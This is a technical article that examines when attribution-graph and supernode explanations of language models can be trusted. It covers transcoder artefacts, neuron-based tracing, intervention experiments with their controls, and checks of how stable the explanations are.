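Suppose that in the original model, an early Copenhagen feature adds 2 to the Copenhagen signal and activates a Denmark feature, which makes a later layer add another 2. A cross-layer Copenhagen feature in the replacement model can produce the same total by adding 2 directly at each layer.

| Late Copenhagen signal | Original model | Cross-layer version |
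|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4 | 4 |
| Denmark feature switched off | 2 | 4 |

The two versions agree perfectly on the prompt, so there is no error node. An annotator would draw a "Copenhagen" box with an arrow to "Denmark". That box would pass the checks from the earlier sections because the diagram has no loop, the input shares don't vary, and the error share is zero.

We can't split the box into "early Copenhagen" and "late Copenhagen" here because the transcoder has already merged the two stages into one feature. The name "Copenhagen" is only partly right, since in the original model half of the feature's output depends on the country. We could detect this by suppressing the Denmark signal in the original model and checking whether the late Copenhagen signal falls.

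### A transcoder that memorises

Training can reward a transcoder for using the wrong mechanism. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, demonstrates this with a model so simple that we know exactly how it works. He calls the note preliminary and asks readers to have low confidence in its claims.

The original model receives a list of numbers and returns their absolute values. It handles each number separately, using

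|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. A transcoder trained on random lists finds almost exactly these features. Olah then made one list, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), appear again and again in the training data. The transcoder developed a new "datapoint feature" with the activation

ReLU(λ p·x − b)

which writes p to the output. The original model has no special mechanism for p. But the ordinary solution needs three active features for this list and the new one needs only one, so the sparsity penalty favours it. Olah found that the feature forms only with both repeated data and pressure for sparsity, and that the product of the two determines whether it does.

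An example with λ = 1 and b = 2 shows what goes wrong, assuming the ordinary features stay off near p. The table shows the first three numbers.

| Input | Original model | Datapoint feature |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
| (0.9, 1, 1) | (0.9, 1, 1) | (0.9, 0.9, 0.9) |

The transcoder has zero reconstruction error on p, but lowering the first number lowers all three of its outputs. A graph for p would show the model recognising a familiar list, when the model actually performs three independent calculations.

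Olah's proposed fix uses the Jacobian, a table of how much each output changes when we nudge each input. For the three numbers above, the original's Jacobian has 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere, while the datapoint feature's consists entirely of 1s. He therefore adds a penalty to the training:

‖J_MLP − J_transcoder‖²

Computing both tables in full would take a lot of computation, so he compared their effects on random vectors instead. This removed the datapoint feature, but some ordinary features remained slightly wrong.

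The fix may not work as well in language models. A transcoder can satisfy the penalty with features that have large weights but are barely active, and some sparsity penalties do little to discourage such features. Matching the Jacobian exactly may not even be desirable. If a concept is spread over ten neurons that also serve other concepts, the Jacobian will reflect those other concepts too, and a clean explanation should leave them out.

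### Why cross-layer features may skip steps

Olah notes that transcoders can go wrong in only limited ways because they imitate the model one step at a time. Cross-layer transcoders can go wrong in more ways, since an early feature can write the results of later steps in advance. Lange and colleagues, in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, argue that the standard training method rewards this. They first published the argument on LessWrong after a one-week research sprint, and a paper version appeared at ICML in 2026.

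Their toy model has four inputs, each +1 or −1, and checks whether a differs from b and c also differs from d. Its first layer computes

e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

If a = 1 and b = −1, then e = 1 and f = 0. If a and b are equal, both are 0. The second layer combines the results:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

This gives 1 if both pairs differ and 0 otherwise. The model needs both layers because the second layer's only input is the first layer's output.

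The researchers trained both kinds of transcoder on all 16 possible inputs. The per-layer version recovered the two steps. The cross-layer version also reproduced every output perfectly, but it had no active features in the second layer. Instead, eight first-layer features acted as a lookup table. Four of them activated on the four inputs for which the answer is "true" and wrote that answer directly to the second layer's output. The other four handled the cases where a pair matched.

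A supernode diagram of the cross-layer version would show arrows from the inputs to the comparisons and to the answer, but none from the comparisons to the answer. That diagram would be wrong, because the original model can't find the answer once the connection between its two layers is cut.

The incentive comes from the form of the sparsity penalty. Ameisen and colleagues join the vectors a feature writes to different layers into one long vector and base the penalty on its length. If a feature writes vectors of length 1 to nine layers, the combined vector has length √9 = 3, whereas nine separate features that each write a vector of length 1 to one layer have a total length of 9. The penalty also levels off for large values, so a feature that is already strongly active can write to more layers with almost no increase in the penalty.

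Lange and colleagues found signs of this in real models. In a cross-layer transcoder for GPT-2, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while per-layer transcoders had similar numbers throughout. When graphs for Gemma-2-2B used a cross-layer transcoder, nearly all the contribution to the answer came from the first two layers, but with per-layer transcoders it was spread fairly evenly across layers. This evidence is indirect, as the researchers say. Collapsing harmless repetition would also move features to earlier layers, so we can't tell from this pattern how much of the shift is unfaithful.

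Some readers of the post questioned whether skipped steps matter if the outputs are right. One argued that unfaithfulness is a problem only when it leads to wrong predictions on new kinds of input. Lange replied that two methods of multiplication can give the same answer on every input and still be different methods. His stricter standard seems right for supernode diagrams, which usually make claims about intermediate steps.

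### Two accounts of a software licence

The choice of transcoder can change what a diagram shows. Lange and colleagues studied how Gemma-2-2B continues the MIT licence, a standard software licence, after the words "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". The next word in the licence is "sell".

In the per-layer graph, two supernodes combine to produce the answer. One promotes forms of "sell", and the other responds to lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more such verbs. The researchers therefore think the model uses general knowledge of grammar, plus some memorised information. The cross-layer graph suggests pure memorisation, because its important features connect mainly to features in the first two layers that identify particular tokens or are active almost everywhere.

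The verb features seem to be real. They were active at the expected position in 11 of 20 new prompts containing lists of present-tense verbs, and in none of 20 control prompts. Suppressing them changed the model's prediction from "sell" to "selling", and had a similar effect on an invented licence that the model can't have memorised. The researchers found no counterpart to these features in the cross-layer graph. But they concede that the model may rely on memorisation here, in which case the per-layer transcoders would be adding structure that the model doesn't have.

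They suggest several fixes, none of which they have tested systematically. The one they consider most promising would penalize a feature separately for each layer it writes to, so that the penalty for writing to nine layers would be 9 instead of 3. A commenter who tried something similar on Qwen 3 models saw little change in how active features were distributed across layers. Another option is to let each feature write only to the next few layers, which would prevent the longest shortcuts but not the shorter ones. For a model with 80 layers, a limit of five would also reduce the number of layer pairs from about 3,200 to 400, so training would take less compute.

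Other researchers are replacing the transcoder with a different design. In *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2025) split an MLP layer into tens of thousands of small specialised layers, only a few of which are in use at once. They call the result faithful, meaning that it accurately reproduces the layer's output. As the toy models above illustrate, a replacement can do that without using the same mechanism.

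### Tracing neurons instead

Another option is to build graphs from the model's own MLP neurons instead of transcoder features, as Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) do in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. Neurons are part of the original model, so nothing has to be reconstructed and the graphs have no error nodes. This also rules out errors from a transcoder memorising a list or skipping a layer.

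The usual objection to graphs built from neurons is that concepts are spread over too many neurons for the graphs to be readable. Arora and colleagues argue that earlier comparisons were biased against neurons because they measured the MLP's output, where the neurons' contributions are already mixed together. Measuring the neurons' activations directly made the circuits about 100 times smaller. They also say that Ameisen and colleagues compared transcoders only with neurons above an activation threshold, and never tried their full tracing method on neurons.

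Their main test uses Llama 3.1 8B and sentence openings like "The parents", which should continue with "are", not "is". They keep the neurons with the highest attribution scores, set the others to their average activation, and measure how much of the model's preference for the right verb remains. About 200 neurons were enough to preserve nearly all of that preference.

This kind of score depends on the details of the experiment, as *transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust* found for three well-known circuits. In a discussion of *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a commenter suspects, but hasn't verified, that recent work on neurons has another problem. When researchers remove very many nodes, their effects can cancel in just the right way, so a small circuit may look sufficient when it isn't.

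Using neurons also makes the edges less exact, because the effect of one neuron on another passes through nonlinear functions that transcoders would have replaced. One of these in Llama is x · σ(x), where σ(x) is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on x. Arora and colleagues hold σ(x) at its value on the prompt. At x = 2, σ(x) is 0.88 and the output is 1.76. If we halve x to 1, the frozen version predicts an output of 0.88, but the true output is 0.73. They also freeze attention patterns and normalisation, so neuron graphs also can't explain why a head attends where it does.

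Grouping remains just as difficult. For the Dallas question, the method found 257 important neurons. The researchers picked out 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them by hand into six groups, which match the categories Lindsey and colleagues used for Haiku. The researchers call the match striking, but they knew these categories in advance, and the diagram leaves out more than 90% of the neurons.

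The groups are also debatable. The "Dallas" group consists of one neuron that responds mainly to Houston and another that responds to various places in Texas, and either could have been put in the "Texas" group. The "Say Austin" group includes a neuron described as promoting words ending in "un".

The best evidence that neurons are meaningful units comes from an experiment that didn't group them. Arora and colleagues took one neuron, described as responding to "is" in statements about state capitals, and varied its activation on 50 questions like the Dallas one. In most cases, changing this one neuron could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state. But few neurons may be this easy to name, since Patel and colleagues' pipeline left most neurons ungrouped on similar questions.

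## What do interventions on supernodes prove?

Researchers test a graph, whether it consists of transcoder features or neurons, by changing something inside the original model and measuring the effect. Most of the published support for supernode diagrams comes from such interventions. A successful intervention shows that something in the group matters, but it is much weaker evidence for the arrows, the names and the choice of members, partly because researchers have a lot of freedom in how they run the test.

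### Constrained and iterative patching

A cross-layer transcoder feature is awkward to change because it writes to many layers. Ameisen and colleagues point out that the obvious method, adjusting each layer's output as the model runs, can count the same effect twice.

Suppose a layer-1 feature adds 1 to the MLP output of each of layers 2 and 3, and that in the original model, layer 3 adds its 1 only because it copies what layer 2 added. Removing the feature should lower the total by 2. But once we subtract 1 at layer 2, layer 3 has nothing to copy and adds 0. Subtracting another 1 there takes it to −1, so the total falls by 3.

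Constrained patching avoids this by fixing the changed outputs in advance.

1. Run the original model on the prompt and record its MLP outputs and attention patterns.
2. Choose the features to change, a factor M by which to multiply their activations, and a range of layers.
3. For each layer in the range, calculate how the new activations alter what the features write there, and adjust the recorded MLP output by that amount.
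4. Hold the MLP outputs in the range at these values and let the later layers compute theirs afresh, with attention patterns still fixed.
5. Compare the later features and the output with those from the first run.

In the example, step 3 lowers each layer's output by exactly 1, so the total falls by 2.

The drawback is that the MLPs in the range can't respond to the change. If the source feature is in layer 1 and the range runs to layer 5, a feature in layer 3 receives a different input, but the fixed outputs of layers 4 and 5 remove at least part of the effect this would have had. The measured effect therefore depends on where the range ends. In the "DAG" acronym example, the "Analytics" features act mainly through features such as "say _A", in layer 13 and beyond. Ameisen and colleagues expected the effect of suppressing the "Analytics" features to level off before the range reached layer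 13, then shrink as the range covered those later features.

Iterative patching recalculates the features inside the range, so it captures how a change in one feature can alter later ones. However, the transcoder has to encode and decode the activations repeatedly, and its errors can cascade. The responses inside the range also come from the transcoder, not the original MLPs, so the method assumes part of what the experiment is meant to test. Ameisen and colleagues prefer constrained patching for checking edges.

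### Direct edges pass almost automatically

As the previous section noted, an experiment with frozen attention is almost certain to confirm a direct edge. If we multiply the source's activation by M, the target's input changes by

(M − 1) × A(s→t)

where A(s→t) is the edge weight, apart from any change in normalisation. The experiment does little more than calculate the edge again. Ameisen and colleagues add that confirmation is guaranteed if the range ends at the layer where the target reads its input. Only effects further downstream test the graph.

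Merging nodes worsens this problem. In the invented example from the section on merging, a "Texas" box contained a legal feature, which responds to "statute", and a cities feature, which promotes "say Austin". Suppressing "statute" would lower the box's total activation, and suppressing the box would lower "say Austin". Both arrows would pass the test, although no path leads from "statute" to "say Austin". We would discover this only by suppressing "statute" and checking "say Austin" directly.

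A prediction of no effect can also be informative. In the graph for "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one path starts from the words "plays" and "sport" and another from Jordan's name. Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the group at the start of each path in turn. Each intervention had a large effect on the "basketball" logit and a comparatively small effect on the other group. This supports the claim that the paths run in parallel, and the result could easily have been different.

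### The researcher's choices

Ameisen and colleagues usually try several layer ranges and report the one with the largest effect on the output. This is reasonable because constrained patching needs an end layer, and a badly chosen one would hide a real effect. But picking the largest of many results makes weak effects look stronger. If an irrelevant group had an independent 10% chance of a noticeable effect at each of 17 end layers, it would have an 83% chance of at least one (1 − 0.9¹⁷). Neighbouring ranges give similar results, so the true figure would be lower. For their systematic comparison of influence and ablation effects, the researchers instead used a fixed range of three layers, starting at each feature's own layer.

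The second choice is how strongly to intervene. Ameisen and colleagues often find that setting features to zero isn't enough to change the answer, so they use negative multiples of the original activations. When they add features that were inactive on the prompt, they often use activations well above the normal level. They suspect they have to overcompensate because their experiments capture each mechanism only incompletely, even when the features do play the role shown in the graph.

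The example from the first section shows what a negative factor does. "Texas" supplied 2 of the total input of 3 to "say Austin".

| Factor M | Supplied by "Texas" | Total input to "say Austin" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (unchanged) | 2 | 3 |
| 0 (switched off) | 0 | 1 |
| −1 | −2 | −1 |
| −5 | −10 | −9 |

Only the second row shows what happens without "Texas". A factor of −1 has twice the effect of switching the feature off, and −5 has six times. At −5, a feature with an edge of 0.5 would cancel the whole input of 3. Strong steering can therefore show that a feature is able to affect the answer, but not how much the answer normally depends on it.

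In the acronym example, suppressing "say _A" at −1 had only a minor effect on the output, while suppressing it at −5 had a visible effect. Ameisen and colleagues attribute the weak effect partly to the group having a single feature and acting only indirectly, through "say DA_". That is plausible, but researchers who raise the strength until each group has an effect will rarely find a group that fails the test.

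Researchers also change whole groups of features at once. Ameisen and colleagues see single features as partial contributors to a step, so changing one may do little when several others do the same job. But a group passes this test if enough of its members work, so the test can't show that each member belongs. For example, adding five irrelevant features to a working "Texas" group would probably leave the result unchanged.

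Finally, the case studies mostly check only the direction of a change, which is reasonable because the local replacement model predicts the size of changes poorly. But a drop in the likelihood of the original answer is weak evidence, since many kinds of damage to a model would cause one.

### A sum that fits and one that doesn't

It is easy to read too much into a single intervention result. On the addition prompt "calc: 36+59=", Ameisen and colleagues reversed the sign of the features for a number ending in 6, and Haiku confidently answered 98 instead of 95. One neat explanation is that the model still has the approximate size of the sum but, without the 6, adds the remaining 9 to itself, which gives 18 and therefore a last digit of 8.

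If that were right, suppressing the 9 should make the model add 6 to itself and answer 92, but it answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn that such numerology should be taken with "a grain of salt". Random last digits would produce at least one match in two attempts 19% of the time (1 − 0.9²). Reversing a sign also isn't the same as removing a digit, so it is unclear why the model should behave as if one were missing.

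The evidence is stronger for the broader claim that the computation divides into two paths. In both cases the tens digit stayed the same. Suppressing the features for the rough size of either number weakened the rest of the approximate-size path but did not affect the last-digit path. The experiments do not support a particular rule for what the model does when one path is damaged.

### Swapping one answer for another

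A more demanding test is to make the model give a specific different answer. Birardi and Paulo did this with the supernodes from their probe-prompting pipeline for Gemma-2-2B. For example, to change the answer from Austin to Sacramento, they suppressed features from the Texas groups and added features from the California groups. They didn't freeze attention, so it could change in response to the intervention, and a direct effect was no longer close to guaranteed.

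The researchers used four kinds of question: the capital of the state containing a given city, the author of the book in which a character appears, the founder of the company that makes a product, and the first name of the painter of a picture. Each kind has three concepts. For the capitals, these are the city, the state and the capital. By default, the researchers add the source features with a factor of −2 and the target features with a factor of 20. A swap is a hit if the model's continuation contains the new answer or a distinctive part of it.

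The paper describes adding the features' output at each downstream layer. This appears to be the simple method that Ameisen and colleagues avoid because it leads to double counting. The factors may therefore be a less precise measure of the intervention's strength than they seem, but the same is true for the controls.

There are two controls. The matched random control changes the same number of features, with the same spread over layers, but draws them from outside every group related to the question. It tests whether changing that many features is enough to produce the effect. The influence-matched control ignores the labels and takes the most influential features in each graph until their total influence equals that of the labelled features. It tests whether the groups have an effect only because they contain influential features.

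| Question | Pairs | Labelled groups | Random | Influence-matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US capitals | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Books | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Products | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| Paintings | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

In the first three domains, the labelled groups succeed far more often than the controls. The paintings result is much weaker, because the influence-matched control covers only 56 of the 90 pairs. On those pairs, the labelled groups succeeded in 16.1% of cases and the control in 7.1%, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.23). The abstract of the conference version, *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, reports the predicted steering behaviour in all four domains, which seems too strong for paintings.

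The random control also shows that a fall in the original answer proves little. At the default settings, random features suppressed the original capital in 83.4% of attempts, compared with 92.8% for the labelled groups. For the other three questions, random features suppressed the original answer more often than the labelled groups. These interventions were very disruptive because they included strong amplification as well as suppression. Even so, a researcher who looked only for a fall would have concluded that random features explained the answer.

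### How much comes from searching

The results for the labelled groups are the best of several attempts. For each pair, Birardi and Paulo tried all seven combinations of the three concepts and counted a hit if any combination worked. If none did, they searched for a better amplification factor, first on a coarse grid from 0.1 to 20 and then in finer steps where the model's output began to change most quickly. The table shows the hit rate at each stage. The second column of results uses the single combination that worked best for each type of question.

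| Question | All three concepts | Best fixed combination | Best combination per pair | With strength search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US capitals | 31.4% | 43.6% | 69.8% | 72.8% |
| Books | 6.7% | 66.7% | 76.7% | 77.8% |
| Products | 23.5% | 34.1% | 41.7% | 41.7% |
| Paintings | 4.4% | 6.7% | 13.3% | 18.9% |

For the capitals, the choice of combination accounts for most of the improvement, and searching for a better strength adds only three percentage points. The 43.6% figure is a better guide than 72.8% to how often an intervention planned in advance would work.

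The best fixed combination usually leaves out the concept that appears in the prompt. For books, changing the book and author features worked in 66.7% of cases, but also changing the character features reduced the success rate to about 6%. Birardi and Paulo suggest that these features reflect what the model has read, not what it should say next.

Making an intervention stronger doesn't always help either. Most of the successful factors were near 2.4 or 6.9. Factors of 50, 100 and 200 turned none of 80 near misses into successes. For one swap from Ohio to Oklahoma, a factor of 5 worked, but a factor of 20 made the model begin its output with a fragment of computer code.

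Both controls had the same search over strengths as the labelled groups, and the random control also counted the best of three draws. But neither could choose among seven combinations, as the labelled groups could, so the comparison in the first table isn't quite even. Comparing single attempts at the default strength avoids this problem. For the capitals, the labelled groups then succeed 31.4% of the time and random features 4.6%.

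Even that random figure is doubtful, because the paper gives 0.7% for the best of three draws with a strength search, which can't do worse than a single draw. The paper also gives two hit rates for the labelled groups on products, 41.7% and 50.0%. The gaps for capitals, books and products are too large for these discrepancies to explain, but the exact figures should be read with caution.

The controls are also fairly easy to beat. The random features exclude everything the pipeline grouped as relevant to the question. The influence-matched features are easy to beat for a different reason. Across the capitals graphs, about 53% of the influence comes from features that have the same role in both graphs of a pair. For example, features that mean "capital" are important on every such prompt, but changing them can't favour Sacramento over Austin.

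A stricter control would select the most influential features that are active for the target but not for the source, regardless of their labels. If these features worked as well as the supernodes, the success would come from choosing features that differ between the two prompts, and the grouping would add little. Birardi and Paulo don't report such a control.

### Two groupings that pass equally well

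Birardi and Paulo also compared their groups with human ones. Only the Dallas graph has a public human grouping, so Dallas was always the target, and each of the other 49 states was used as the source. The features to suppress always came from the automatic pipeline, so the comparison varied only the features to amplify.

| Features amplified | States redirected to Austin | Average number per attempt |
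|---|---|---|
| Automatic groups | 40 of 49 | 96.5 |
| Human groups | 38 of 49 | 4.0 |
| 100 most influential, unlabelled | 6 of 49 | 100.0 |
| Human features with shuffled labels | 0 of 49 | 3.4 |

A difference of two states is too small to favour either grouping, and each succeeded on some states where the other failed. Yet more than 95% of the 458 features in the automatic groups are absent from the human diagram.

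Both groupings must therefore contain features that affect the answer. But the test can't show which grouping is right, or whether either is. Features that directly promote "Austin" can produce the new answer whether or not the model normally reaches "Austin" through Texas. The swap also doesn't separately test the arrow from "Dallas" to "Texas". A small group can change the answer if its few features have strong effects, and a large group can change it if it contains enough useful features, even if many others do nothing. Birardi and Paulo don't claim to have identified the full mechanism.

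The same human features failed completely when their labels were shuffled. This shows that the labels help to pick useful features, but it doesn't help us choose between two sensible groupings, because the researchers used the labels to decide which features to amplify. Shuffling the labels therefore changed which features they moved as well as how the features were grouped. The features amplified in the shuffled version had less than a third as much influence per attempt (0.004 compared with 0.014).

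In an earlier version of the influence control, the labels and the choice of combinations together made a large difference. Birardi and Paulo first gave the 21 most influential Dallas features the pipeline's labels and tried all seven combinations, which redirected 63% of the states. When they moved the same 21 features as one unlabelled set, the figure fell to 6%. About 90% of these features were already in the automatic groups, so most of them were relevant, and the difference came from being able to leave some of them out.

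We can learn more about a group from a failed swap than from a successful one. When the researchers tried to change the model's answer from the founder of Microsoft to the founder of Oculus by changing only the "company" groups, the model produced "Rift", an Oculus product, instead of "Palmer", the founder's first name. They suggest that these groups represent products more than companies. Although they proposed this explanation after seeing the result, it gives a specific reason to question the "company" label, which a successful swap would not have done.

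### Switching off groups on the Dallas prompt

Arora and colleagues ran a simpler experiment with ADAG, setting every neuron in one group to zero and recording the new probabilities. ADAG's groups consist of the model's own neurons, so the experiment didn't require patching transcoder output or using a negative factor. Llama 3.1 8B normally gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5% on this prompt.

| Group switched off | Most likely answer | Other likely answers |
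|---|---|---|
| "capital city first token" | "Texas", 93.4% | "Oklahoma", 3.2% |
| "Dallas Texas" | "Austin", 52.7% | "Oklahoma", 22.1%; "Atlanta", 11.8% |
| "capital city initiation" | "Austin", 87.9% | "Texas", 9.3% |

Switching off any of the other 22 groups listed changed the probability of "Austin" by less than 2.5 percentage points.

The kind of error is more informative than the fall in "Austin". Without the first group, the model names the state instead of its capital. Switching off this group had the same effect on two other questions. In one, the model answered "California" instead of "Sacramento", and in the other, "Georgia" rose to 96.5% as "Atlanta" fell. Without "Dallas Texas", the model gives more weight to places in the wrong state. The first group therefore seems to help the model name a capital, while the second seems to identify the relevant state. General damage would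 be unlikely to produce such distinct errors.

This experiment has no matched random control. The other groups are a poor substitute because many of them concern other states, such as "Hawaii Hilo", and may barely be active on a question about Dallas. A fairer comparison would switch off a random set of neurons that matches the "Dallas Texas" group in size, distribution across layers, and total attribution.

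The result also doesn't show whether the model reaches "Austin" through Texas or directly from Dallas, because switching off the combined "Dallas Texas" group would make "Austin" less likely in either case.

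## Which checks show that an explanation should not be trusted?

It makes sense to start with the checks that take the least work. Looking for a loop in a diagram is far easier than switching off groups in a model, and a loop is sometimes enough to show that the explanation should not be trusted. The table therefore begins with checks that need only the diagram or the graph behind it, and ends with experiments on the original model.

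| Sign | Failure it points to | What to do next | What a pass does not show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrows lead from a box back to itself | Merging early and late steps | Split the box where paths leave and re-enter it | That the remaining paths exist |
| Members of a box take very different shares of their input from another box | A path that no features support | Trace the path through the unmerged nodes | That the box has the right name |
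| Members push the same target in opposite directions | Effects that cancel inside the box | Give the suppressors their own box | That no suppressor is missing |
| Error nodes supply much of a box's input | A step the transcoder missed | Draw the unexplained input as an arrow | That the transcoder copies the model's own steps |
| The main claim changes with the number of groups or the pruning threshold | A result of the annotator's settings | Keep only what the versions share | That the underlying graph is right |
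| A rival name predicts activity on a new input better | A wrong label | Rename the box and reread the path | That the box has the effect its name suggests |
| A contrasting prompt activates features absent from the first graph | A silent feature that affects the answer | Add the feature and trace its inputs | That other contrasts would reveal nothing |
| Changing the question changes only the token where the edges start | Missing attention computation | Compare interventions with frozen and free attention | That attention played no part |
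| Another dictionary, or neurons, give a different route | An artefact of one set of features | Test the disputed step in the original model | That the two don't share an error |
| Matched random features change the answer as often | General disruption | Drop the causal claim | That each arrow and member is right |

A failed check rarely condemns a whole diagram. It usually puts one arrow or one label in doubt.

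### A lead or an explanation?

The number of checks worth running depends on what the graph is for. Patel and colleagues treat circuit tracing as a way to generate hypotheses. In their example of rhyming poetry, graphs and steering experiments suggested that Haiku plans ahead, and other researchers then studied planning in separate papers. A wrong hypothesis wastes some time when a graph is used this way, but an explanation that other people will rely on needs to pass tests that could refute it.

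An attribution graph may not provide even a lead. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This is their own judgement, not a measure of accuracy, and a graph that gives no insight isn't necessarily wrong. But the estimate suggests that the published case studies come mostly from prompts on which the method worked, so someone who traces a new prompt should expect less insight than those studies show.

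Strict testing is more important when researchers search for surprising graphs, because a wrong label or a missing feature can also make a graph look surprising. Patel and colleagues screened 1,000 graphs of Wikipedia sentences and used a language model to score each one on five criteria, including whether the computation differed from what a knowledgeable person would expect.

Suppose, for illustration, that 10 of the 1,000 graphs show a truly unexpected mechanism and the judge flags them all, but errors make 5% of the other 990 look unexpected too. The judge then flags about 60 graphs, and only one in six of those flags is correct. The rarer truly unexpected mechanisms are, the larger the share of flagged graphs that are mistakes.

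### Changing one choice at a time

A stability check repeats the analysis with a different but equally reasonable choice, to see whether the claim survives.

1. Write the claim down in one sentence, such as "Gemma reaches 'Austin' mainly through Texas features".
2. Regroup the same graph with a different number of groups, or with a different person or program.
3. Change the pruning threshold and group the features again.
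4. Rebuild the graph with another transcoder dictionary or with neurons.
5. Trace several paraphrases of the prompt.
6. For each version, record whether the claim holds, which nodes are in the diagram and how they are grouped.

The first step keeps us from quietly changing the claim to fit each new diagram. The fourth step is possible because the rest of the method, as Ameisen and colleagues point out, also works with per-layer transcoders or neurons.

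Asking for more groups always changes the grouping, so we need to look at how it changes. The two groupings differ only in detail if "Texas" splits into "Texan cities" and "Texan law", but they conflict if half of "Texas" moves into "Dallas".

The usual scores for supernodes may not reflect such changes. The last phase of Patel and colleagues' pipeline merges and drops groups, which reduced the average number per graph from 11.1 to 8.3, but the score for feature detection only rose from 92.3% to 93.4%. Both versions score well on that measure, so checking whether they support the same claim requires comparing them directly.

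Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured the stability of an older kind of circuit, whose nodes are mostly whole attention heads and MLP layers. They used three standard tasks and three models, the largest with about a billion parameters. They compared circuits using the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them.

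| What changed | Average Jaccard index |
|---|---|
| Redrawing prompts from the same set, with repeats | 0.56 |
| New prompts of the same general kind | 0.79 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.80 |

Changing the settings could matter much more. On a task that required naming a year later than the one in the prompt, two combinations of settings gave circuits of 10 and 28 edges in a one-billion-parameter Llama model. The circuits shared only 3 of their 35 distinct edges (a Jaccard index of 0.086). Yet they disagreed with the full model on almost the same share of prompts, 20% and 19%, so their outputs gave no reason to prefer either one.

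We can't assume that supernodes are as unstable as these circuits. The circuits summarise many prompts, while an attribution graph covers only one, so there is no set of prompts to resample. But the choice of settings affects both.

### Measuring agreement between groupings

The Jaccard index can also measure how far two annotators chose the same features. To compare how they sorted those features, we can use the adjusted Rand index, which is based on pairs:

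ARI = (T − E) / (M − E)

T is the number of pairs that share a box in both groupings. P₁ and P₂ are the numbers of pairs that share a box in the first and second groupings, and N is the total number of pairs. Then E = P₁P₂ / N is the value of T we would expect by chance, and M = (P₁ + P₂) / 2 is the value T would need for a perfect score.

For example, suppose features D1 and D2 respond to Dallas, T1 and T2 respond to Texas, and A1 and A2 promote "Austin". These six features form 15 pairs. The first annotator puts the features in three boxes of two, so P₁ = 3. A second annotator might do either of the following.

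| Second grouping | P₂ | T | E | M | ARI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 moves into the "Dallas" box | 4 | 2 | 0.8 | 3.5 | 0.44 |
| "Dallas" and "Texas" become one box | 7 | 3 | 1.4 | 5.0 | 0.44 |

Both changes give an index of 0.44, even though they affect the diagram differently. Moving T1 changes the strength of some arrows but leaves a "Texas" step in place. Merging the boxes removes the step that the diagram is meant to show. We can't tell from the index alone whether the diagram still supports the claim, so we also need a list of the features that moved.

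The correction for chance also matters because raw counts can overstate agreement. The annotators treat 12 of the 15 pairs alike in the first case and 11 in the second, but most of these are pairs that both annotators split between different boxes, which easily happens by chance when there are several boxes.

Neither index works directly when we change the dictionary, because the two graphs then have different features. But both graphs have the same tokens and outputs, so we can compare how much of "Austin" traces back to "Dallas" in each and look for an intermediate Texas step.

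### Neurons and transcoder features

Patel and colleagues changed the basis in this way when they compared Gemma's transcoder features with its neurons on 100 questions about capitals. They took care to make the descriptions comparable. For example, a neuron can have a negative activation, so they described its positive and negative behaviour separately and used whichever description fitted the prompt.

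| Basis | Nodes kept per graph | Nodes grouped | Share grouped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcoder features | 44.6 | 26.8 | 60.2% |
| Neurons | 148.1 | 32.1 | 21.6% |

The researchers kept up to 150 neurons per graph so that the number of grouped nodes would be similar. This probably widens the gap in the last column, because it adds neurons with less influence. Likewise, on the hand-annotated graphs, the pipeline grouped 54% of the top 50 features but only 45% of the top 150. That drop is much smaller than the gap between features and neurons, so ranking depth is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

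On a question about Wilmington, the graph built from features had groups for Philadelphia and New Jersey, and the graph built from neurons had neither. This doesn't show which graph is wrong, and neither does the missing "Vermont" group for Burlington. Many neurons together might represent Vermont even though none of their descriptions mentions it, so the missing group is weak evidence that the model skips the state.

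Agreement between the two bases would be more informative. If a graph built from neurons also has a Texas step, a faulty transcoder can't be the reason for it. But both graphs have frozen attention, so both could still miss whatever that leaves out.

### When paraphrases disagree

A claim that fails on a paraphrase may still be true of the original prompt. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) found a separate circuit in GPT-2 for each of 1,000 sentences that test whether the model matches a verb to its subject. The sentences followed several templates, and the circuits fell into two sets according to template. Circuits within each set overlapped substantially, but the two sets had almost nothing in common.

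Wu and colleagues conclude that the model uses different circuits for different phrasings. They doubt that anyone can find one circuit for a whole task, because there are countless ways to phrase it. Méloux and colleagues built each circuit from a whole set of prompts, which can average out such differences, and they didn't paraphrase the sentences about verbs. This may explain why their average of 0.80 for paraphrases seems to contradict Wu and colleagues' conclusion.

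Two circuits can also look different but do the same thing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied a copying task in which the model is given a sequence like "A B C D … A B C" and must continue it with "D". They varied only how common the tokens were in the training text and extracted 75 circuits from five models.

The circuits for rare tokens were larger and had different edges, but this didn't show that the model uses a special mechanism for rare tokens. Edges found with one group of tokens also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, the edges shared by most of the groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeated runs on equally common tokens also gave different circuits. The researchers use the term "phantom specialization" for this mismatch, in which circuits have different edges but those edges help across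 groups.

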